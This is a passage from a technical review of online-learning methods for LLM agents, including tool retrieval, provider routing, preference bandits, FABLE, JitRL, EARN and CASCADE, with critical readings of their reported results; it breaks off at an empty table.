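The main results come from repeated passes over the same requests, which raised recall by 3.3 to 5.6 points. A deployed agent sees each request once, and in that setting the gains were 0.8 to 2.2 points. Pan and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned for repeated passes, so better tuning might raise the single-pass gains. The paper describes no separate test requests, so some of the larger gains may come from memorising the requests.

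Better fixed methods often helped more than feedback. With a weaker embedding model from Alibaba, one pass of feedback raised recall by 1.4 to 2.0 points. Switching to OpenAI's model raised it by 13.1 points on ToolRet-Customized, 9.1 on UltraTool, 5.4 on ToolRet-Web and 0.6 on ToolRet-Code. The reranker used only the tools' texts, and it beat the combination of OpenAI embeddings and repeated feedback by 10.7 points on ToolRet-Web and 2.3 on ToolRet-Code. Much of the information that embedding search missed in those two collections was therefore already in the descriptions. The learner beat the reranker on the other two collections and is much faster, because a reranker runs a model on every pair of request and description it compares.

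Pan and colleagues tested poor descriptions directly by replacing the full documentation of some ToolRet-Code tools with a short, ambiguous line. Recall fell, and feedback recovered some of the loss. The method can therefore partly compensate for bad documentation, but a developer who noticed the problem could have restored the full text before the first request.

Better retrieval doesn't guarantee better task results. Pan and colleagues list function-call accuracy among their measures, but their tables contain only retrieval scores. Their only result for finished tasks comes from questions that each require several documents. The share of correct answers on these rose from 0.55 to 0.68, apparently in a single run.

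The method also handles new tools more easily than a learner that starts each tool from nothing. In one test, retrieval still improved when half the tools were missing until halfway through the stream. Failed calls help a new tool because they push existing tools away from requests those tools can't serve. If the new tool's description is reasonable, it then starts closer to those requests than the existing tools are.

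### Several providers of the same tool

An agent that searches the web may have to choose between providers such as Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo. They do the same job, so their descriptions give little reason to prefer one. But they differ in speed and answer quality, and their speed varies with load. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) presents a router that learns which provider to call for each question.

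The obvious approach is to reward quality and subtract a penalty for delay: $\alpha u-(1-\alpha)\tau$, where u is the answer's quality and τ is the delay, both scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.4. A provider that answers instantly with a quality of 0.1 scores 0.04. A provider with a quality of 0.65 and the maximum delay scores 0.26 − 0.6 = −0.34, so the router would prefer the nearly useless answer. The alternative is to divide:

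$$V=\frac{u}{1+\tau/L}$$

In this formula τ is the delay in milliseconds and L is the delay that the operator considers acceptable, which was 1,500 ms in the experiments. If the slow provider takes exactly that long, it scores 0.65/2 = 0.325 and the fast one scores 0.1. If time is measured in units of L and each call takes one unit plus its delay, V is the quality delivered per unit of time. A provider with zero quality scores zero however fast it is, but a faster answer can still beat a better one. For example, an instant answer with a quality of 0.4 scores higher than an answer with a quality of 0.74 that takes 1,500 ms.

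The router predicts quality with LinUCB, using an embedding of the question as the context and separate weights for each provider. It tracks each provider's delay with a running average. The exploration bonus is smaller for providers whose predicted quality is well below the best, so the router wastes fewer calls on them. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, provides feedback by scoring each answer in about 64 ms. In a test with two providers, a router trained on these scores reached 88% to 98% of the F1 score it got with rewards from a 30-billion-parameter model.

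Chu and colleagues recorded the providers' answers in advance and simulated the delays, including intermittent overloads. The table shows results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated reasoning steps. The three providers were a 7-billion-parameter model (64% correct), a 1-billion-parameter model (52%) and a system based on DuckDuckGo (12%). The accuracy ranges cover three load patterns.

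| Policy | Accuracy | Mean delay | Answered within 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the 7B model | 0.633–0.657 | 1,238 ms | 70% |
| Bandit that ignores the question, subtracts delay | 0.412–0.464 | 286 ms | 100% |
| LinUCB, subtracts delay | 0.539–0.580 | 577 ms | 92% |
| LinUCB, divides by delay | 0.580–0.631 | 645 ms | 90% |

Compared with always calling the best provider, the router halved the delay but lost a few points of accuracy. An agent that works in the background would do better always calling that provider. Part of the division formula's gain in the table also came from the other bandits giving quality too little weight. When Chu and colleagues raised α to 0.9, the simple bandit's accuracy rose from about 0.43 to 0.57, and LinUCB with subtraction came within a point of the division formula. The formula's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't require tuning α.

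The three web-search services were closer in quality, and the router beat the simple bandit by 2.2 F1 points. Almost all of the gain came from the 106 questions (out of 200) on which the services' answers differed most in quality. The router was 4.4 points better on those questions and half a point worse on the 85 where the choice of service made no difference.

The simulated delays may also have favoured the router. They made DuckDuckGo a fast but weak provider, the case the router's formula handles best. In live calls, DuckDuckGo was the slowest of the three, averaging 2.2 to 2.8 seconds against 0.3 to 0.7 for Brave. When Chu and colleagues sampled delays from the live calls, the router scored 0.582, the simple bandit 0.581 and a fixed provider 0.542. Learning still helped, but the choice of formula made almost no difference, since a provider that is both weak and slow ranks low under either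 one.

A simple fallback rule can also beat the router when a provider fails. In a replay where Brave went down halfway through, an agent that tried another provider after a failed call scored 0.400 with a fixed first choice and 0.304 with the router. Without the fallback, the fixed choice scored 0.134 and the router 0.254. Fallback works because an outage produces an error. It can't help when a provider returns a poor answer without an error, which is where a learner that judges the answers has an advantage.

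### Preferences that users don't state

When a user says "Order me a cappuccino" and the agent has six ways to order coffee, neither the request nor the descriptions show which one the user prefers. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, give this choice to a small learner on the user's own machine, which they call a local harness. They call the tools "skills". Each request goes through three steps:

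1. A language model assigns the request to one of ten domains, such as travel or finance, which narrows the choice to six skills.
2. The local learner picks a default skill. One version keeps a table of each skill's success rate for this user and domain. The other runs LinUCB on 96 numbers computed from the words of the request, the skill's name and the domain.
3. The language model checks whether the request names a specific skill. If it does, the agent uses that skill instead of the default.

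The agent then observes whether the choice was right and updates the learner. Gan and colleagues tested this in three runs, each with 50 simulated users making 500 requests apiece. One request in ten named a skill. Users with fixed habits always wanted the same skill in a given domain. For users with varying habits, the right skill for each request was drawn at random from the user's own distribution over the six skills. The table shows the results with Qwen3-30B. Regret is the number of wrong choices in 500 requests, and accuracy is the percentage of correct choices on new requests after learning stopped.

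| Method | Fixed habits: regret | Fixed habits: accuracy | Varying habits: regret | Varying habits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no history | 377 | 23.9 | 378 | 24.3 |
| Language model, last five successes in prompt | 364 | 27.2 | 373 | 25.4 |
| Language model, all success counts in prompt | 270 | 53.4 | 344 | 32.9 |
| LinUCB alone | 140 | 80.4 | 282 | 39.5 |
| Success-rate table plus check | 126 | 82.5 | 295 | 41.6 |
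| LinUCB plus check | 136 | 84.3 | 265 | 46.2 |

Without history, the language model did no better than the 25% accuracy it would reach by getting the one named request in ten right and picking at random among six skills for the rest. Both versions of the harness made far fewer mistakes than the agents with memory in their prompts.

In Gan and colleagues' results for users with fixed habits, the success-rate table had lower regret than the LinUCB version on all three models tested, although their text says LinUCB had the lowest regret on every model and for both kinds of user. Once a user's one preferred skill is known, further exploration only causes mistakes. LinUCB was better for varying habits, where a lucky first success can mislead a learner that doesn't explore.

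Even the best results leave room for improvement. A user with fixed habits has one preference to discover in each of ten domains. Trying the six skills in turn would take an average of 2.5 wrong calls per domain, or 25 in total, but the success-rate table made between 103 and 126 mistakes, depending on the model. Some came from the first step, which put about 5% of requests in the wrong domain even with GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested. Others may come from how the harness learns from explicit instructions. If a user who normally orders from one coffee service asks for another just once, the harness records a 100% success rate for the second service, which can outrank 30 successes in 31 attempts for the usual one. Skipping the update whenever the user names a skill would avoid this.

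### Why the same statistics fail in a prompt

The agent with all the success counts in its prompt had the same kind of data as the local learner, so much of the difference must come from how it used the data. Gan and colleagues put LinUCB's ranking into Qwen3-30B's prompt in four forms. On requests that didn't name a skill, the model chose something other than the top-ranked skill 61% to 87% of the time. Its choices were right 41% to 46% of the time when it followed the ranking and 12% to 17% when it didn't.

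A strict prompt rule to pick the highest-ranked skill didn't solve the problem. The model still departed from the ranking on 69% of these requests, and its accuracy on requests that named a skill fell from 96% to 89%. A better prompt with worked examples helped an agent that had success counts, but the agent still made 312 mistakes, compared with 262 for the harness in the same run. Having the model summarise the user's history as a written persona gave no improvement over having no history.

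One line of code can pick the largest of six numbers every time, so a program should make that choice when the numbers are reliable. How much this helps may depend on the model. For users with fixed habits, putting success counts in the prompt gave a regret of 270 with Qwen3-30B and 209 with GPT-5.2. Newer models may follow such a ranking more closely, but only Qwen3-30B was tested for how often it departed from the ranking.

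### When feedback is poor or the request gives the answer away

Gan and colleagues also tested less reliable feedback, with Qwen3-30B and users with varying habits. In the noisy condition, 20% of the rewards had the wrong value. In the sparse condition, the learner got feedback on half of the requests. In the drift condition, every user's preferences changed completely after 250 requests. The table shows regret over 500 requests.

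| Method | Clean | Noisy | Sparse | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no history | 373 | 376 | 376 | 377 |
| Language model, all success counts in prompt | 339 | 360 | 355 | 357 |
| Success-rate table plus check | 292 | 324 | 309 | 334 |
| LinUCB plus check | 262 | 322 | 306 | 304 |

The harness stayed ahead of the language-model agents in every condition, but noise removed more than half of its advantage over the model with no history. Noise did more damage than missing feedback because a wrong reward pulls the estimates toward the wrong values as well as slowing learning. LinUCB's lead over the success-rate table shrank from 30 mistakes to 2 with noisy feedback and 3 with sparse feedback, so a developer who expects imperfect feedback may reasonably choose the simpler table.

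The two versions also differed under drift. The success-rate table kept relying on counts from before the change, and its accuracy on new requests was 29.6%, down from 42.2% without drift. LinUCB reached 41.6%, against 45.6% without drift, because its exploration bonus led it to retry other skills once the ones it had been choosing most began to fail.

In the most informative test, Gan and colleagues changed how much the requests revealed by replacing a share of the ordinary ones with requests that described something only the right skill could do, without naming the skill. One example is a request for a travel service that compares fares by date and links to booking partners.

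| Share of requests with a hint | LinUCB plus check: regret | Language model, no history: regret | Language model, last five successes: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 373 | 369 |
| One third | 254 | 270 | 262 |
| Two thirds | 235 | 149 | 143 |
| All | 216 | 36 | 31 |

With hints in a third of the requests, the harness was only slightly ahead of the language model, and with hints in two thirds, the language model, without any learning, made far fewer mistakes than the harness. The harness couldn't benefit much from the hints because it uses the language model only to look for a skill's name. This result supports the fifth condition for online learning, that no fixed policy already has the knowledge. A developer can test this condition before building a learner by sampling real requests and checking how often a person could tell from the text which tool the user wants.

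### Asking users before learning from them

People can often state a preference if the agent asks. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FABLE, which combines their answers with later feedback. It sits outside a frozen agent and decides how the agent should work for one user. In the main test, it chose among 18 combinations of whether to use only the current message or the whole conversation, whether to verify information or ask for missing details, and how to word the reply.

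Feedback covers only the combination the agent used, so learning about each of the 18 combinations separately would be slow. FABLE instead uses a linear model with weights for each component and each pair of components, so a complaint about a long reply lowers the score of every combination with long replies. It explores with Thompson sampling, which draws a random set of weights from the learner's current distribution over them and takes the action that scores best under those weights. Uncertain options sometimes score best and get tried, which is also the purpose of LinUCB's bonus. FABLE removes forbidden actions before it chooses, so it can't skip a mandatory confirmation to explore.

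The model treats the user's initial answers as a limited number of artificial observations, so later feedback can outweigh them. Jin and colleagues tested the effect on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark with working tools. The simulated users preferred either short replies or more explanation. Each learner learned from about ten tasks per type of user, then ran on new tasks with learning switched off. The table averages 240 test runs per version. Preference match measures how well the length of the reply suited the user, on a scale from 0 to 1.

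| Version | Preference match | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without FABLE | 0.435 | 60.8% |
| Learning, no initial answers | 0.553 | 58.3% |
| Initial answers, no learning | 0.693 | 62.5% |
| Initial answers and learning | 0.717 | 62.5% |

Asking the user improved the preference match much more than learning from feedback did. Adding the user's initial answers to the learner raised the match by 0.163, while adding learning to the initial answers raised it by 0.024 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.045). Even that gain may not come from the updates alone. The full version also writes well-supported preferences into the agent's persistent notes, and a version that learned without writing these notes scored 0.686, slightly below the version with no learning.

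The test found no clear change in the share of tasks completed after learning, but it was too small to rule out a moderate gain or loss (the confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.3 to +5.8 points). Ten tasks is a very short learning period, and reply length is an easy preference to ask about. Learning might add more over hundreds of tasks, or for habits that users can't easily describe.

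Jin and colleagues ran a second test on math problems with one simulated user, using 30 problems for learning and 50 for testing, and repeated it five times. The average reward was 0.366 with updating and 0.235 without it. The reward combined correct answers and preference match with a penalty for more costly styles of explanation, so this gain doesn't show that the answers got better. FABLE gave 243 correct answers out of 250, and the agent without it gave 240. Even if the agents differed on only those three problems, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time.

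Putting the user's full profile in the prompt required no learning and scored higher than FABLE on preference match, 0.795 against 0.711. But it gave the fewest correct answers of the three methods, 236 out of 250.

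## Correcting the model's action probabilities with past returns

Yu and colleagues' scoring layer itself ranks every tool in the library, so it can override a sensible thought from the model, as it did on the first link-shortening request. A learner can avoid this by keeping the model's own proposals and only shifting their probabilities according to how similar actions turned out before. For that request, the model would probably propose a few link tools, and the learner would only have to use past results to choose among them.

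Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a method of this kind, JitRL, in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on websites and text games, where an action is a click or a typed command, but it would work the same way if each action were a tool call.

### From finished episodes to a record of returns

When an episode ends, a language model acting as an evaluator reads the whole run and scores every action. For websites, the scale runs from −3 to +3. The sign shows whether the action was useful, and the size shows how certain the evaluator is. In the games, the evaluator matches its scores to the game's own points. The program then converts the scores r into discounted returns:

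$$G_t=\sum_{u=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,u-t}\,r_u$$

The constant γ sets how much credit an action gets for the scores of later actions. Suppose the evaluator scores three actions 1, 0 and 3. With γ = 0.5, the setting for the games, their returns are 1.75, 1.5 and 3, so the middle action gets credit for leading to the last. With γ = 0.1, the setting for websites, the returns are 1.03, 0.3 and 3. An action's return on websites is thus almost the same as its own score, so credit assignment depends almost entirely on the evaluator.

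JitRL stores each action with its return and a compressed description of the state in which the agent took it. For a web page, the description is the URL with identifiers replaced by placeholders, plus whatever the agent has typed or selected on the page. The pages for editing customer 123 and customer 456 become the same state, so the agent can apply what it learned on one to the other.

At the next decision, JitRL retrieves up to ten stored records from similar states, N(s). It estimates the value of the state as their average return, V(s), and the value of a candidate action as the average return of the records with that action, Q(s,a). The difference is the advantage:

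$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Suppose an agent must find customer reviews on a shop's administration site, and ten records match. Six are clicks on "Catalog" with an average return of −1, and four are clicks on "Marketing" with an average return of 2. Then V is 0.2, and the advantages are −1.2 for Catalog and 1.8 for Marketing. JitRL divides both by the largest absolute value, which gives −0.67 and 1.

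When a candidate has no matching record to average, JitRL gives it the optimistic value V(s) + α/|N(s)| with probability λ and otherwise sets its Q to 0. Li and colleagues use α = 5, with λ = 0.05 on websites and 0.65 in the games. They expect the bonus, α/|N(s)|, to shrink as experience accumulates, but JitRL retrieves at most ten records, so the bonus never drops below 0.5.

### Deriving the update

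JitRL multiplies the advantage by a constant β and adds it to the model's logit for each action:

$$z'(s,a)=z(s,a)+\beta\,A(s,a)$$

This rule follows from a trade-off between choosing better actions and staying close to the model. Let π be the model's probabilities over the candidates and π′ the new ones. The learner looks for the π′ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi'(a)A(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a\pi'(a)\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

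The first sum is the expected advantage. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π′ equals π and grows as they separate. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation attaches a multiplier μ to that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π′(a) to zero gives

$$A(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}+1\right)+\mu=0$$

Solving for π′(a) and collecting everything that is the same for all actions into a constant Z gives

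$$\pi'(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(a)\,e^{\beta A(a)}$$

Taking the logarithm of this expression gives the additive rule, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The larger β is, the more the agent follows past returns rather than the model's own choices. The correction multiplies the odds of action 1 over action 2 by $e^{\beta(A_1-A_2)}$.

Subtracting V has no effect by itself, since V is the same for every candidate. It matters only because JitRL then divides by the largest advantage, which makes β vary from state to state. The correction is as strong when two actions differ in average return by 0.01 as when they differ by 3, so JitRL can turn noise in the evaluator's scores into a strong preference.

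Li and colleagues prove that the rule is the exact solution for given advantages, but this does not show that the advantages are right. Their proof that the estimates converge to the true values requires the number of retrieved records to grow without limit, whereas JitRL uses ten.

In the published version of the customer-review example, the model scored Catalog 0.90 and Marketing 0.70. The update changed these scores to 0.40 and 1.40. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of clicking Marketing, the correct link, would rise from about 45% to 73%. Because JitRL samples from these probabilities, it would still click the wrong link about one time in four.

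The starting scores in this example are close together, as is typical. In all six published examples, they lie between 0.30 and 0.95, so the odds of the model's preferred action over any other are at most about 1.9 to 1. Corrections of about 1 easily reverse such preferences. A model with strongly peaked log-probabilities would need a larger β. If a model doesn't expose log-probabilities, JitRL prompts the model for a confidence between 0 and 100 for each action and converts it to a logit, so the method can run on a hosted model. The derivation then starts from these reported confidences, which may differ from the probabilities the model would act on.

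### Results on websites and games

WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on working copies of several kinds of website. Li and colleagues ran each task five times in a row with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every learner kept what it had gathered from one run to the next. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

| Method | What it carries between attempts | All five attempts | Fifth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
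| Static agent | Nothing | 35.63 | 36.30 |
| Memory | Full transcripts in the prompt | 41.36 | 43.00 |
| Reflexion | Written self-criticism | 41.08 | 42.12 |
| AWM | Written routines from past runs | 39.37 | 40.32 |
| EvoTest | A rewritten prompt, notes and settings | 39.24 | 42.49 |
| JitRL | Returns of past actions | 46.98 | 51.35 |

JitRL scored 15 points higher than the static agent on the fifth attempt. Pasting old transcripts into the prompt, a much simpler method, gained nearly 7 points, a little under half as much. JitRL's gain was largest on the shopping site (25.00 to 45.83) and smallest on GitLab, a site for managing code (38.24 to 45.00). JitRL also scored highest on the fifth attempt with GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the two sites where Li and colleagues tested those models.

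The protocol favours methods that learn from past attempts, because by the fifth attempt the agent has already tried the identical task four times. In deployment, a user whose request failed might retry only once or twice.

The games came from Jericho, a collection of text adventures, and the agent played each one 50 times. In Library, JitRL averaged 25.9 points, compared with 21.5 for EvoTest, the strongest alternative, and 10.0 for the static agent. In the same order, the averages were 53.0, 46.8 and 8.5 in Zork 1, and 3.1, 2.6 and 0.2 in Zork 3.

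### Comparison with training the weights

Li and colleagues report that JitRL beats WebRL, a reinforcement-learning method that trains the model's weights on web tasks. The two methods use different backbones in the main comparison and the same backbone in two further comparisons in the appendices. All three comparisons use WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks.

| Set-up | JitRL | WebRL |
|---|---|---|
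| JitRL on Gemini 2.5 Flash, WebRL on Llama 3.1 70B | 60.00 | 46.06 |
| Both on Llama 3.1 8B, learning over five attempts at each test task | 32.97 | 27.27 |
| Both on Llama 3.1 70B, learning only from other tasks beforehand | 40.88 | 46.06 |

The first row is weak evidence about the methods, since the backbone may explain the difference. The second row has a problem too, because its two GitLab scores evidently don't cover the same tasks. JitRL succeeded 30.00% of the time and WebRL 23.53%, and the smallest number of tasks that allows both percentages is 170, more than the whole test set contains.

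WebRL scored about five points higher than JitRL in the third comparison. The set-up suits WebRL, because it included a large set of practice tasks and neither method could learn during the test. JitRL's result is still impressive, as the unmodified Llama model succeeded on only 12.70% of the tasks. Weight training seems to be better when a developer has plenty of practice tasks in advance, and JitRL may be better when the agent has to learn from a handful of attempts.

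The game results support the second half of that conclusion. In Zork 1, with Qwen3-32B as the backbone for both, JitRL averaged 42.1 and GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for training weights, averaged 16.2. After Li and colleagues tuned GRPO's settings, it reached 40.7, close to JitRL's score on the same model, but it needed 3,200 practice games where JitRL needed 50. They compare the 40.7 with a JitRL score of 53.0 and attribute both to Qwen3-32B, but 53.0 is the Gemini result.

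Li and colleagues estimate that training WebRL's 70B model took 154 hours on 16 high-end GPUs and cost $9,856. JitRL's run of the benchmark cost $290, so they report a more than thirtyfold saving. But running the static agent cost $200, so learning added $90, or 45%, and this extra cost continues as long as the agent learns. After about 110 runs of the benchmark, it would equal WebRL's training bill. JitRL is cheaper to start with and for small workloads, but a company with a very large, stable workload might spend less by training once.

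### How much comes from shifting the probabilities

JitRL retrieves relevant past actions and uses them to change the logits. A developer could separate these two steps. Li and colleagues tested a version that retrieves the same records but puts them in the prompt. The table shows the average success rate over five attempts.

| Version | Admin site | Reddit site |
|---|---|---|
| Static agent | 39.46 | 39.60 |
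| Records in the prompt | 48.35 | 54.57 |
| Records change the logits | 52.31 | 57.64 |

Changing the logits added 4.0 points on the Admin site and 3.1 on the Reddit site. Putting the records in the prompt had already produced 69% of the total gain on Admin and 83% on Reddit, so what the agent retrieves matters more than how the program applies it. The extra points are consistent with Gan and colleagues' finding, in work on user preferences, that a model often ignored a ranking in its prompt.

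Li and colleagues also tested whether the records help with new tasks by letting each agent retrieve memories only from tasks other than the one it was attempting.

| Site | Static agent | Best other learner | JitRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admin | 36.96 | 47.83 | 48.37 |
| GitLab | 37.25 | 37.75 | 38.73 |
| Map | 31.19 | 34.86 | 35.78 |
| Reddit | 36.43 | 52.71 | 55.04 |
| Shopping | 23.44 | 31.77 | 36.98 |

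JitRL's gains differ widely by site. It gained 13.5 points on Shopping but only 1.5 on GitLab, which is about three more successes in 200 tasks and could easily be chance. Its lead over the best other learner is under 1.5 points on three of the five sites, so on new tasks most of the benefit comes from having any useful memory at all.

All of these tasks also use websites that appear in the memories. The agent gets new requests on familiar pages, so individual clicks still recur, which satisfies the first condition for online learning. The test doesn't show that experience on one website helps on another.

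Records from a familiar page can also mislead the agent if they come from a different task. For example, clicking "Marketing" on the same home page is right for finding reviews but wrong for editing a product. When JitRL compares a state with its records, its published settings weight the agent's recent actions at 0.7 and the task at only 0.3. At the start of an episode, when there are few recent actions to compare, records from a different task could therefore steer the agent toward the wrong action.

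### When past success holds an agent back

Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* that methods like JitRL keep favouring actions that have earned reward before, even when those actions lead to no further progress. For example, an agent in a text game might find a key and open the first door in every attempt, earning the same points each time, but never get any further.

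Under JitRL's formulas, a steady record of moderate success with one action discourages all the others. If all ten retrieved records are for opening the door and have a return of 2, then V and Q are both 2 and the advantage of opening the door is 0. On websites, an untried action usually gets Q = 0, so its advantage is −2, which becomes the maximum penalty after the division.

With the settings for the games, JitRL can make the opposite mistake and keep departing from a sequence that works, because it gives an untried action the optimistic value 65% of the time, however many episodes the agent has played. Sun and colleagues measured this as the share of the last four episodes that matched the run's best score. In 50-episode sessions on five Jericho games, the share was 5% for JitRL and 55% for EvoTest.

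Their method, EARN, deals with the first problem by comparing each score with a progress frontier. The frontier is the highest score the agent has reached in at least two of its last five episodes, and it never goes down. If the last five scores were 10, 12, 10, 15 and 12, the frontier is 12, because the agent has reached 15 only once, which could be luck.

After every block of five episodes, EARN takes the best one and gives credit to the actions that led to each increase in score. For example, if four actions led to an increase, they get credits of 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02 when the new score is no higher than the frontier, and 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1 when it is higher. EARN also computes a second set of credits after every episode. These work like JitRL's discounted returns but use changes in the game's score, with small bonuses for new outcomes and penalties for fatal errors. EARN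 doesn't need a language model to judge the steps.

EARN then rescales the combined credits at each state to a common spread and changes the model's probabilities with the same exponential formula as JitRL. The rescaling weakens the frontier's effect. Where the records contain only repeated progress, EARN favors a credit of 0.02 over one of 0.01 as strongly as it would favor 1 over 0.5. The frontier matters at states where one action led to new progress and another led to the usual score. Unlike JitRL, EARN does not penalize untried actions, since a candidate without records gets no positive or negative credit.

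To address the second problem, EARN stores the best sequence of actions so far and replays it in the last four episodes. Before each step, the program checks that the situation matches the recorded one and that the action is available. If a check fails, the model goes back to proposing actions. In the final episode of one game, the replay ran for 22 steps and reached 12 points before a check failed. The agent then chose its own actions and finished with 22 points.

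Sun and colleagues compared EARN with JitRL and four other methods on the same model, Gemma 4 31B. They tested five Jericho games, five tasks from the science simulation ScienceWorld and the survival game Crafter, each with three session lengths. EARN had the highest average score over the last four episodes in 23 of the 33 settings and tied for the highest in eight others, all in ScienceWorld.

The scoring window is also the replay window, so the measure directly favors replay. To test how much replay contributes, Sun and colleagues removed parts of EARN on two games.

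| Version | ZTUU | Zork III |
|---|---|---|
| JitRL | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| EARN without replay | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| EARN without credits from the best episodes | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| EARN without credits after every episode | 16.5 | 5.0 |
| EARN | 20.8 | 4.0 |

Without replay, EARN still beat JitRL, but it lost well over half of its lead on both games. The credits after every episode helped on one game and hurt on the other.

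JitRL's advantage over EvoTest disappeared as sessions got longer. It beat EvoTest on all five Jericho games with 30 episodes of 30 steps, on two with 50 episodes of 50 steps, and on none with 70 episodes of 70 steps. This fits the argument that JitRL's credits stop helping once the agent has found a routine, although the number of steps per episode increased along with the number of episodes.

In this protocol the agent repeats one task 10 to 70 times and knows which attempts are the last. That suits a nightly job that makes the same calls every time, though a script could also do that job. An agent serving a stream of different users has no final episodes, so it would need another way to decide when to stop exploring. ScienceWorld is closer to real use because it changes the objects and materials between episodes, so the agent often can't just replay earlier actions. EARN won clearly there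 on the two electrical-conductivity tasks and mostly tied on the others.

### Actions the model never proposes

The formula for π′ keeps an action with probability zero at zero, whatever its advantage. JitRL asks the model for three candidates at each step and EARN asks for five. If no candidate is a link shortener, past returns can't help, whereas a scorer that covers the whole library could still find one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that JitRL can't discover an action the model would never generate.

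They soften the limit by adding actions from the retrieved records to the candidates. An agent that once found the right tool can then choose it again even if the model doesn't propose it. JitRL gives such an action a starting logit of 0 and calls this neutral. In the published examples, which use stated confidences, 0 is slightly below the logits of the model's own candidates. But log-probabilities are never above 0, so unless the program rescales them, an action from memory would start at least as high as the model's top candidate.

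### Errors by the evaluator

JitRL's returns depend on the accuracy of the evaluator's scores, and the evidence on such scores is mixed. The best judge Fan and colleagues tested labelled about four in five steps correctly, but finding the one step that ruined a long run is much harder. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that a plain LLM judge found that step in 2.0% to 3.6% of failures, and a more structured method found it in 28% to 31%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts of Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents.

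Agreement with a label also may not show how much an action changed the outcome, which is what JitRL needs to know. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured this directly in the household text game ALFWorld. Zhang returned the game to chosen points in past runs, tried the agent's action and four alternatives, and let the agent play on several times after each action. The difference in success rates shows how much the agent's action mattered. Zhang then compared these differences with scores from a 72-billion-parameter judge.

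Within a run, the typical rank correlation between the two was 0.114, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This comparison used only three replays per action, which makes the replay results noisy, so the true agreement may be higher. With 16 replays, the correlation was 0.775, but Zhang could compute it for only 13 of 43 runs, and the confidence interval included 0 at its lower end.

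Zhang also used the judge's scores to choose where in 30 failed runs the agent should try something different. This succeeded 3.5 percentage points more often than choosing a point at random (interval 0 to 9.0). The scores probably contain some useful information about which steps matter, but less than the judge's confidence suggests.

JitRL's gains show that a rough evaluator can be good enough in some settings. WebArena tasks take about six steps on average, so there are few places to misassign credit, and in the games the evaluator is given the score changes. Averaging over several records reduces random errors, but not consistent ones. If the evaluator always rated refunds issued without the eligibility check as successful, JitRL would keep favouring that mistake.

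## Learning which past experience to show the model

JitRL and the scoring layers act after the model has finished computing. An agent can also learn by changing what the model reads, for example by adding records of past tasks to the prompt. These records can affect more than the choice of tool, because a worked example also shows the model which arguments to pass and when to stop.

### From written criticism to learned retrieval

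Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an early method of this kind, uses its written criticism of a failed attempt only to retry the same task. CLIN, published later that year (Majumder et al., 2023), keeps its notes across tasks and updates them after every episode. The notes describe cause and effect, such as that one action is necessary for a certain result or that another doesn't contribute to it. Such a rule may still apply in new surroundings, where criticism of one failed run often won't.

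Many later systems keep a growing collection of notes or past runs and retrieve the entries most similar to the new request. Feedback affects what goes into the collection but not how entries are retrieved. Suppose two stored runs both concern short links, and one contains a step that only worked for a particular user's account. Both look equally similar to a new link request, so the agent may keep retrieving the bad one. A system that learns which entries to retrieve would detect that this run tends to precede failures.

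### How CASCADE chooses a case

CASCADE, the method of Guo and colleagues, stores solved tasks as cases, each with a request and the answer that worked. For every new request it does the following:

1. Retrieve. A fixed embedding model finds the 32 most similar cases. A second small model, called a reranker, reads the request together with each case and estimates how likely the case is to lead to a correct answer. The program picks the case with the highest estimate plus an exploration bonus, as in LinUCB.
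2. Reuse and revise. The frozen model reads the request and the chosen case and adapts the old answer.
3. Retain. If the new answer is right, the program stores it as another case. It discards failures.

The program updates the reranker's last layer after each task and the rest every 32 tasks. It uses ordinary gradient training, but the reranker is a small model outside the backbone. The reranker uses the same weights for all cases, unlike OLIVIA, which learns separate weights for every tool. A success with one case therefore changes the scores of similar ones, and a new case gets a sensible score before its first use.

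Guo and colleagues split the regret into two parts. Let $\bar R(q,c)$ be the probability that the model answers request q correctly after reading case c. If $c_t$ is the case the agent chose, $c_t^*$ is the best case in the bank, and the best possible answer earns 1, the loss on task t is

$$\underbrace{1-\bar R(q_t,c_t^*)}_{\text{coverage gap}}+\underbrace{\bar R(q_t,c_t^*)-\bar R(q_t,c_t)}_{\text{retrieval regret}}$$

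Suppose the best stored case would give a 70% chance of success, but the agent picks one that gives 40%. The coverage gap is 0.3 (1 − 0.7), and only more experience can reduce it. The retrieval regret is also 0.3 (0.7 − 0.4), and better selection could remove it.

The proof that both losses shrink assumes that similar requests keep coming back and have similar solutions, and that the model always has some chance of success. These assumptions are close to the first two conditions for online learning. The coverage gap can still shrink very slowly. If requests effectively vary in $d_0 > 1$ dimensions, the bound on its average over $T$ tasks falls as $T^{-1/d_0}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 4 times as many tasks with two dimensions and 1,024 times as many with ten.

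### What learned retrieval added

The main experiments used Qwen3-32B on 12 tasks that each need a single answer, such as diagnosing a patient, routing a bank complaint or writing a database query. The table shows the average success rate over each stream.

| What the model reads besides the request | Success rate |
|---|---|
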